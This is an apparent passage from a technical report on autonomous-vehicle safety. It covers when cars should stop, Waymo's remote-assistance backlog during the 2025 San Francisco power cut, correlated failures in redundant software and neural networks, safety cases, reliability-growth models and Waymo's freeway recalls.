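Developers therefore face pressure both to stop for hazards and to avoid needless stops. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) attributes the flooding fault to overcorrection, because some earlier Waymo cars had stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. Its only evidence is a video on Reddit, so this is little more than a guess. The guess is plausible, though, because a rule that stops cars for all standing water would be safe in San Antonio's floods but would disrupt traffic after ordinary rain.

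Unnecessary stops can also reduce safety. Take a detector like the one in the earlier camera example, with only 0.2% of its alarms correct. Suppose that ignoring a correct alarm leads to a crash one time in ten and that ignoring a false one is harmless. The risk of carrying on after an alarm is then

0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. If a stop in a live lane leads to a crash one time in 1,000, then stopping at every alarm is five times as dangerous as ignoring them all. If the car can instead reach a parking bay at a risk of one in 100,000, stopping is 20 times safer than carrying on. All of these risks are invented, but the comparison is one that a developer has to make, and it depends on where the car is as much as on the detector.

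The best argument for having several degraded modes is that a weak alarm can justify a lower speed or a longer gap to the car ahead, since these do little harm if the alarm is false. Stopping in traffic needs stronger evidence, or a situation in which driving on would be much worse.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A railway crossing is the clearest case on the road. A heavy freight train can need more than a mile to stop, and it can't steer around a car. Suppose that a car 5 metres long is on a crossing 10 metres wide when its main computer fails. At 5 m/s it needs up to

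(10 + 5) / 5 = 3 seconds

to clear the tracks. The backup has to keep the car moving for those 3 seconds and stop it only on the far side, so the car must be fail-operational for at least that long. It also needs to know that it is on a crossing, which it can take from a stored map. In normal driving, it should not enter at all until there is room for it beyond the tracks.

An aircraft needs its controls for much longer. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, so it must remain fail-operational until it lands, perhaps hours later. A multirotor drone can hover, but hovering drains its battery and requires a good estimate of its own movement. Landing immediately requires the same estimate, which Ingenuity had difficulty making on its last flight.

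Drones can still degrade gracefully after some failures. In 2014 Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea showed that a quadcopter can keep flying after it loses a propeller if the controller stops controlling which way it faces. The drone then spins continuously, but the controller can still steer and land it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, concludes that no response is safe for every robot, because an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. For example, cutting the power to a two-legged robot on a staircase would make it fall.

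### Resuming the task

Stopping usually leaves the task unfinished, as it did for Cao and colleagues' robot arm. To recover, a system needs another way to do the task under the changed conditions.

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, describes a six-legged robot that adapted to damage. The researchers simulated the undamaged robot to build a map of thousands of gaits and their predicted speeds. They then damaged the real robot in five ways, including removing a leg. When its performance dropped, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured the result, and revised its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until no untried gait was predicted to be much faster. The robot took less than two minutes to find a way to walk.

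Like the wet road in the braking example, the damage changes the movement that a given command produces. But the robot could try several bad gaits because a stumble in a laboratory does no harm. Two minutes is also far too long to respond to most road hazards. A car could experiment like this only after stopping somewhere safe, where few of its faults would show up.

### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

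When a driverless car is stuck, a person looking at its camera images can often resolve the problem in seconds. Waymo's remote staff give advice but do not drive the car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

Remote assistance works well as a fallback when cars get stuck at different times for different reasons. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

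Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of a large power cut. Its software treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo eventually paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves.

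Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors in March that the cars coped with the power cut at first but had more trouble as it lasted into the evening (The Voice of San Francisco). City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). A hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is more cars than Waymo had in the city, so the figure probably counts stoppages too.

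The stationary cars caused harm. SFCTA lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

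A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and that each request takes an operator one minute. If each vehicle sends one request every five hours, the fleet sends 200 an hour, which keeps

200 / 60 ≈ 3.3 operators

busy on average. If each vehicle sends one every five minutes, the fleet sends 200 a minute and keeps 200 operators busy.

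Now suppose the company has ten operators, three times as many as it needs on an ordinary day. Together they answer ten requests a minute. If each car drives for five minutes between an answer and its next request, about 50 cars are driving at any time. Another ten are talking to an operator, and the remaining 940 are each waiting about an hour and a half. Most of the fleet is stopped, even though the cars and operators are all working as designed.

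Waymo actually has more remote agents per vehicle than this. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. If each request takes one minute, they could handle about one request per vehicle every 43 minutes. A car that crosses a dark junction every few minutes could exceed that rate even if it requests confirmation at only a fraction of them.

Hiring enough people for the worst day would be very expensive, so operators also need to reduce demand. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for deciding which requests to answer first. The order matters because photographs from the power cut show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and helping a blocked car does not free it until the car in its way moves. A company could also switch the whole fleet to a degraded mode when the queue gets too long, and send cars away from the affected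 area while they can still move.

The connection to remote staff can also fail. Axios reports that the power cut hit mobile phone networks too, so it could have blocked the answers to the requests it caused. The advice may also be wrong. All the companies questioned by Senator Markey's office claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this. Remote staff can help get a stationary car moving again, but the car has to be somewhere it can safely wait.

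Waymo's main technical change after the power cut was to give its cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks. Whether the crossings become riskier depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo's account doesn't include.

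## Do redundant learned components fail independently?

A fallback is most useful when the system seldom needs it. The traditional way to arrange this is redundancy, which gives a system more than one means of doing the same job. Suppose that a car has two channels for detecting pedestrians, each with its own sensor and software, and that it brakes if either channel reports a person. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, the chance that both miss is

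0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. Confirming such a rate directly would take about 300 million demands, but here it seems to follow from two components of ordinary quality. (The car pays for this with more false alarms, since it brakes for the mistakes of both channels.)

The multiplication is valid only if a miss by one channel makes a miss by the other no more likely. A common-cause failure, in which one shared cause such as a power supply or a wrong map disables several components together, breaks that condition. The beta-factor model allows for such failures with a single number, β, the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

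βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 10%, this is about one in 100,000, a thousand times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the first term.

For hardware, Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 for β, the fraction of a channel's failures that it shares with the other channel. He also doubts that β stays constant as components improve. For example, if β is 10% and engineers remove nine-tenths of the faults that affect only one channel but none of the shared ones, β rises to about 53%. Each channel then fails about five times less often, but the two fail together as often as before. Littlewood found little hard evidence about whether this happens.

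### Why separate designs fail on the same inputs

Two channels can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others, even if the channels share no parts and their designers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

Imagine all the programs that developers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. This fraction measures how difficult the input is. If we pick two programs independently at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the operational profile gives

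P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and E[θ] is just p, the failure probability of an average program. So

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance is never negative, so the average pair can't do better than independence. It does equally well only if every input is equally difficult, which is hard to believe of any real task. Littlewood's example is an aircraft's flight software, which has a much harder job when landing in severe wind shear than in level flight through calm air. (A particular pair of programs can still do better or worse than the average pair.)

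The same argument applies to learned components if we replace the programs with all the networks that developers might have trained. Inputs that are rare in everyone's training data will be difficult for most of these networks.

Suppose that fog makes up 1% of demands, that each channel fails on 1% of foggy demands, and that neither fails otherwise. Each channel still fails once in 10,000 demands overall, but the chance that both fail is

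0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million, 100 times the independent estimate. This is true even though the channels fail independently of each other within the fog. If one has failed, there must be fog, and in fog the other is 100 times as likely to fail as on an average demand.

A shift towards harder inputs can remove much of the benefit of the second channel:

| Conditions | One channel fails | Both fail | Reduction from second channel |
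|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fog, 1% failure in fog | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100-fold |
| 20% fog, 1% failure in fog | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 100-fold |
| 1% fog, 10% failure in fog | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10-fold |
| 1% fog, certain failure in fog | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | None |

The joint failure rate rises in proportion to how often fog occurs and with the square of each channel's failure rate in fog, which increases as fog thickens. If both networks always fail in a condition that neither was trained on, the second network provides no protection in that condition.

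Eckhardt and Lee made a similar calculation for systems that follow the majority vote of several programs. In one hypothetical case, 5% of programs failed on the hardest inputs, and nine programs were enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion. When 15% failed on the hardest inputs, it took 21 programs. Voting can make failure more likely on inputs where more than half of all programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs fails about 65% of the time.

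### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

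Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those tests, eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every test that the second failed. The common faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart.

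Redundancy still helped a good deal. We calculate from the published counts that, in an average group of three versions, at least two would have failed on the same test about 37 times in a million, compared with 702 failures in a million for an average single version. That is a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, that the student programmers had worked without a strict development process, and that 200 tests were too few. They said better practice would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, and that the student programmers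 had also done their own testing. They added that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, and that the UCLA study with supposedly different results had counted faults without testing for independence.

The reply is one side's account, but a later NASA experiment supports its main point. The experiment used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and according to Knight and Leveson it also rejected independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), the published paper, lists both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, as authors. Engineers therefore can't assume that versions fail independently just because separate teams wrote them. The experiment left open whether three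 versions are worth their cost, since the same money could pay for more testing of one version.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Neural networks can be at least as alike in their errors as the students' programs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the photographs in CIFAR-10. They measured the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. For two networks with the same error rate p,

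P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

so the last term plays the part of Eckhardt and Lee's variance. In the fog example, ρ is only about 0.01, and that was enough to make joint failures 100 times as common as under independence.

The measured correlations were far higher. Networks trained on the same images had a ρ of 0.71 to 0.74, and changing the architecture or the random starting values made almost no difference. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered ρ to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. At 0.58, with an error rate of about 10%, the chance that one network is wrong when the other is wrong is

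0.10 + 0.58 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

These networks made many errors, and the rare errors of a good pedestrian detector may be less correlated. However, when Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were, ρ was between 0.2 and 0.5 for the most uncertain eighth and close to 1 for the images on which the networks were most confident. A warning based on disagreement within an ensemble would probably miss most of those confident errors.

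Language models show the same tendency. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared over 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Pan and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates did not give the correct probability of joint failure.

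Whether redundant components fail independently matters for conventional software too. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to produce that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Versions from a single model cost less than versions written by 27 students, but they may well be less diverse.

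### Choosing channels that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if developers deliberately use different methods for each version. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the result becomes

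P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is zero if one channel is equally likely to fail on every input. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other. The two channels then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

The best argument for combining different sensors is that a condition that degrades one may not degrade another. Fog droplets are typically around ten micrometres across, much larger than the wavelengths of light that cameras and lidar use. They scatter that light, so both sensors lose range. Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss.

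Suppose that the camera channel behaves as in the fog example. With a lidar channel that has the same weakness, both miss one pedestrian in a million. Now replace the lidar with a radar channel that misses one pedestrian in 100 in any weather. The chance that both miss is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

which is the same as before. The radar channel is 100 times worse than the lidar channel on average, but it is just as good a partner for the camera because it is no worse in fog.

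Surroundings and weather also affect real radar. Its picture is coarse, so a pedestrian beside a parked lorry may be hard to pick out. Heavy rain weakens its signal because raindrops are nearly as large as its wavelength, and wet snow can cover all three sensors at once. Engineers can also reintroduce a common cause of failure after the sensors. If one network combines the data from every sensor, an error in that network affects all of it. If people label the radar data from the camera images, the radar network may learn not to report the pedestrians that those people overlooked.

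Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles. The average correlation between the networks' errors fell to about 0.25. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. The researchers caution that these results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than five views of a digit do.

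They also tried to make networks that saw identical images more diverse by penalizing them during training for repeating each other's mistakes. A mild penalty on two letter-reading networks lowered ρ to about 0.5 and raised their combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. A severe penalty brought ρ below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Errors can become less correlated simply because there are many more of them, and a lower ρ is not useful in that case.

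Later repairs may reduce diversity again. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off for conventional programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. Retraining every channel on the same set of difficult scenes carries a similar risk.

### Errors that spread between modules

The channels discussed so far work side by side, but in many vehicles one module also uses another's output, so errors can pass from one to the other. Fenglian Pan and colleagues modelled this error propagation in 2024. In a physics-based simulator, they varied the weather and injected errors into three modules: two-dimensional object detection, three-dimensional object detection, and localisation, which estimates where the vehicle is.

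Their model gives each module m an error rate that changes over time:

λₘ(t) = baseline rate of m + sum of the rates triggered by earlier errors in other modules

The baseline rate covers errors that begin in the module itself, and each error in another module can raise that module's rate further. This model fitted the simulated errors better than separate Poisson models, which treat each module's errors as independent of the others'.

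An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that the two-dimensional detector makes one error an hour and that each of its errors triggers 0.3 errors in the three-dimensional detector on average. If the latter also makes 0.5 errors an hour of its own, its total is

0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8 errors an hour

If rain triples the two-dimensional detector's errors, the total rises to 1.4, even though the three-dimensional detector performs its own task as well as before. An engineer who looked only at the three-dimensional detector's log might spend months retraining it instead of the two-dimensional detector.

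The researchers knew which errors they had injected into the simulation, but a road log has no such record. When two modules fail one after the other on the road, the first may have passed its error to the second, or the same fog may have affected both. Retraining the first module would prevent the second failure only if the first failure caused it.

### Can engineers test each channel separately?

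If two redundant channels failed independently, they would need far less testing. To show that both fail together at most once in 100 million demands, engineers would only need to show that each fails at most once in 10,000. By the zero-failure bound, this takes about 37,000 failure-free demands per channel for 95% confidence that both bounds hold, compared with 300 million if the pair is tested as a whole.

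Gottschalk and colleagues made the same comparison for a car's perception system. Under their most favourable assumptions, directly testing whether the system is much safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion camera frames, which would cost over a trillion euros to label. Using two independent channels would reduce the requirement to about 52 million frames, but a correlation of 0.01 between the channels would raise it to 37 billion.

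The engineers would therefore have to prove that the correlation between the channels' failures is close to zero, which takes about as much data as they hoped to save. Suppose a fleet runs both channels on a million demands and the first channel fails on 100 of them. If the second channel works on all 100, then by the zero-failure bound it fails on at most about 3% of the demands that defeat the first, and the joint failure rate is at most about three in a million. But a million demands without a joint failure would have given the same bound directly. To bring the 3% down to one in 10,000, the fleet would need 30,000 failures of the first channel, which would take 300 million demands.

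In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that, at the failure rates aviation requires, experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant versions of conventional software fail independently. They also found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to replace experiments.

Comparing the two channels' outputs reveals a failure only when they disagree, so it can miss the most important cases. If both channels overlook the same pedestrian, the log looks normal. Detecting the error then requires another source for the correct answer, such as a person who reviews a random sample of the recordings.

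A modest claim about a known condition such as fog takes much less testing to support, because testers can run only foggy demands, as in importance sampling. If the second channel worked on 100 foggy demands that defeated the first, they could claim that it catches at least 97% of the first channel's failures in fog. This would support a reduction of about 33-fold in the failure rate in fog, far short of the 10,000-fold expected if the channels failed independently, and it would not be evidence about snow.

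## How is the safety argument kept valid in service?

A test in fog supports claims only about performance in fog, and only for the software version tested. A safety case has to combine many such limited results into one argument. The safety case's owner then relies on that argument for years, while the software, routes and roads keep changing.

### A safety case for one component

The table sets out a safety case for an invented pedestrian detector.

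| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters |
| Context | Model version 7 with a given camera, on city streets up to 30 mph, by day and night, without snow |
| Argument | The failure rate in each condition, weighted by that condition's share of use, adds up to less than the limit |
| Evidence | 300,000 test encounters without a miss, in the same mix of conditions as real use; an audit of the labels; driving logs that show the mix |
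| Assumptions | The mix stays as measured; the car stops when it snows; radar finds 99 of every 100 people the detector misses |

The number in the claim comes from a target for the whole vehicle. If the vehicle may overlook one pedestrian in 10 million encounters and radar finds 99% of those the camera misses, the camera's detector may miss one in 100,000. The assumption about radar therefore raises the detector's allowed miss rate by a factor of 100, but it could be false if both sensors fail for the same reason, such as wet snow covering them.

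AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such a case, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: developers trace the hazards of the whole system to the safety requirements that the learned component has to meet.
2. Requirements: they restate these in measurable terms, covering both performance (how far away the detector must find a pedestrian) and robustness (whether it must also do so in rain).
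3. Data: they specify the data they need and justify that the data sets are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: they train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Verification: they test the model against the requirements, with data kept apart from training.
6. Deployment: they integrate the model, test it within the system and monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages.

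AMLAS provides a template argument for each stage, and developers fill it in with their own evidence. It doesn't set thresholds that the evidence must meet, so a weak argument can follow the template completely, and a developer who claims the data is complete still has to persuade an assessor.

Dong and colleagues, whose method weights a classifier's errors by the operational profile, provide the arithmetic for a reliability claim. They start with the hazards of the whole vehicle and derive a limit on the chance that the classifier gets a random input wrong. They then divide the possible inputs into small cells:

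chance of error = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (chance of error in cell i)

This is the same weighted sum as in the rain example, but each condition is now a much smaller cell of inputs. Each cell must be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label, so that the label of one known example applies to the rest of the cell. Images have too many possible cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues sample the cells and estimate the profile from a compressed version of the images. They tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and physical ground vehicles. The safety case must list each simplification as a further assumption.

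### What expires after a change

Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a system's configuration and retest the parts it affects. The elements of a safety case help to identify those parts:

| What changes | Evidence that expires | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through retraining | Its test results, failure rates and service record; alarm thresholds set on its scores | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, records of how often each condition occurs |
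| Other software, such as the route planner | System tests, timing measurements, estimates of how often a missed pedestrian leads to a crash | Test results for the detector alone |
| The camera | Everything measured on the old camera's images | Hazard analysis, safety requirements |
| The ODD, for example to include freeways | Hazard analysis, the mix of conditions, the claim that the data are complete | Failure rates in conditions that both domains share |
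| The world, with no change to the vehicle | Labels and frequencies that no longer match it | Failure rates wherever the correct answers are still the same |

Developers can easily overlook the last kind of change because no engineer made it. An updated model at least has a new version number.

Rerunning stored tests on a retrained model takes little effort, but the results become less convincing with repetition. A test with 95% confidence will pass a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 5% of the time. A team that tests 20 such models, with fresh data each time, can expect one to pass. If the team reuses the same data, it also learns which changes help on that particular test.

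A service record is harder to renew when the model changes. Engineers can replay old camera recordings through the new model, but if it would have braked earlier, the rest of the recording shows a situation that would not have happened. They can simulate what would have happened, but then the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Finding, fixing and checking faults

Failures in service show where a safety case was wrong. A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) is a routine for learning from them. Staff record each failure with the software version, the conditions and the amount of use. Analysts look for the cause, engineers make a fix, and testers check it. Later service records must show that the failure has become rarer. Pan and colleagues treat retraining, a revised policy or a tighter limit on the system's actions as equivalent to a repair.

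Checking the result can take a long time. If a failure used to occur once every D miles on average, the zero-failure bound requires about 3kD miles without a recurrence to show a k-fold reduction. For a failure that occurred once every 100,000 miles, it would take about 300,000 failure-free miles to show any reduction and three million to show a tenfold reduction.

Engineers can follow many faults and repairs together with a reliability-growth model. The usual choice is a Poisson process in which the failure rate λ(t) changes with use. The expected number of failures up to t is

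m(t) = ∫ λ(s) ds

with the integral running from 0 to t, and the chance of exactly n failures is m(t)ⁿ exp(−m(t))/n!. One common version sets m(t) = atᵇ, which gives a current rate of

λ(t) = b × m(t)/t

The rate falls over time if b is less than 1. Suppose a test fleet has 10 failures in its first 100,000 miles and 20 by 400,000. Four times the distance brought twice the failures, so b is 0.5. The average over the whole period is 5 failures per 100,000 miles, but the current rate is half that, or 2.5.

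The model does not show why the rate fell. Engineers may have fixed faults, or the fleet may have moved to easier roads, and only the first is reliability growth. If easier roads caused the fall, the old rate will return when the fleet leaves them. Classical models also tend to assume that a repaired fault stays repaired, which retraining does not guarantee.

### Two years of disengagements

Pan and colleagues fitted a simple growth model to the disengagements that companies testing autonomous cars had to report in California. They used 479 events from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The records are too old to describe today's cars, but they show how much the analysis can affect the conclusion.

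For each company, the expected number of disengagements in month t is

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

so the rate per mile changes by a factor of exp(β) each month. The mileages and 95% intervals in the table follow from the published rates, slopes and standard errors.

| Company | Events | Miles | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
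| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Counting disengagements per mile changes the ranking. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, while Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements and seven times the rate.

The width of the intervals depends on how Pan and colleagues treat variation between months. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its expected value. Real counts often vary more, for instance because a new software release or a difficult route causes several disengagements in one month. Pan and colleagues measure the excess with

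φ = (1/d) × Σ (observed − expected)²/expected

where d is the number of months minus the two fitted parameters. A Poisson process gives a value near 1, and Waymo's was 2.03. They therefore multiplied Waymo's standard error by √2.03 ≈ 1.42, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's slope of −0.021 was nearly two standard errors below zero before the correction and only 1.3 after it. Cruise and Pony AI still showed a clear improvement after the same correction.

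Waymo's cars may have improved over the 24 months, but the result is too uncertain to confirm it. The best estimate is a fall of about 40%, with an interval from a 72% fall to a 28% rise. Pan and colleagues reasonably conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

The correction widens the intervals but doesn't explain the extra variance. φ is also uncertain because it is estimated from at most 24 monthly counts per company. An earlier analysis by Min and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues cite, modelled each vehicle separately and found reliability growth for some manufacturers.

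A larger problem is that disengagements are a weak proxy for danger. A disengagement often reflects a human decision, so a cautious test driver disengages more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Dangerous behaviour isn't counted if nobody takes over. A company can also lower its rate by choosing easier routes, which looks the same as reliability growth in this model.

Cruise's later experience shows the limits of a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom a human-driven car had knocked into its path. The driverless car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The disengagement trend from four years earlier measured how often test drivers took over, so it contained no information about what a car with no driver would do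 after a collision.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Recall filings are a better source on corrective action because the manufacturer has to describe the defect and the remedy. Waymo filed recalls in June and November 2026 after its cars drove into closed parts of freeways.

According to the June filing with NHTSA, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its safety board decided to issue a recall. The filing attributes the defect to a failure to recognise construction zones, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both.

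In the first version of the filing, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised improvements only in general terms. The 2 July version describes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more help available from remote staff. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

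The incidents recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the November recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car drove briefly onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing recurring entries into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It filed the new recall on 19 November with the remedy still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

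Cars again entered closed freeway lanes after the whole fleet had received the June remedy, so the hazard clearly recurred. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* calls the two issues similar. It is less certain that the same fault caused both, because public accounts of the November recall do not give a technical cause. Some of the problem may be new. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covers 4,488 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations. The November recall also describes the defect in terms of closed freeway lanes in general, and a police roadblock differs from a row of cones. The evidence best supports the view that the June remedy was a partial fix, which either left some of the original fault in place or was too narrow for the hazard it was meant to remove.

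The number of cars involved makes the June evidence look stronger than it is. The 13 cars entered closed areas on only three dates, with seven cars doing so on the same day. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, and such clustering also produces a φ above 1.

Incidents occurred on three dates in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or about one every 13 days. If none occurred between 25 June and the end of September, and the cars drove as much on freeways as in spring, the zero-failure bound for those 98 days would be one date with incidents every 33 days, roughly 2.6 times the spring interval. The reports mention no incidents in that period, but the November documents may start their list in October. Engineers reviewing the remedy at the end of September could have judged it a success, yet 11 incidents followed in the next 40 days. More freeway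 driving, more roadworks, a later software release or chance could each explain the change. An outsider would need freeway mileage and software versions for each period to distinguish between these explanations.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. All affected cars had the updated software when Waymo filed the report in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. These violations show that the update did not remove the problem, though it may have made violations less frequent, since the cars may have driven much more after the update than before it.

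### Separate estimates for each situation

Cars rarely encounter closed lanes, so a car can handle them badly and still have a low overall failure rate. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation and updates it with data from service. The data can come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in the vehicle without controlling it.

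Engineers first choose some features of the context, such as rain, wind and time of day. With two values each, these make eight situations. For each situation, the method counts r successes and s failures and calculates

estimated chance of success = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Without any data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the car assigns an 80% probability to clear weather and 20% to fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog. An overall estimate then weights the estimate for each situation by how often that situation occurs.

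Herd and colleagues applied the method to an object detector, using the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes with weather labels. The table shows how well the detector found people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
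| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
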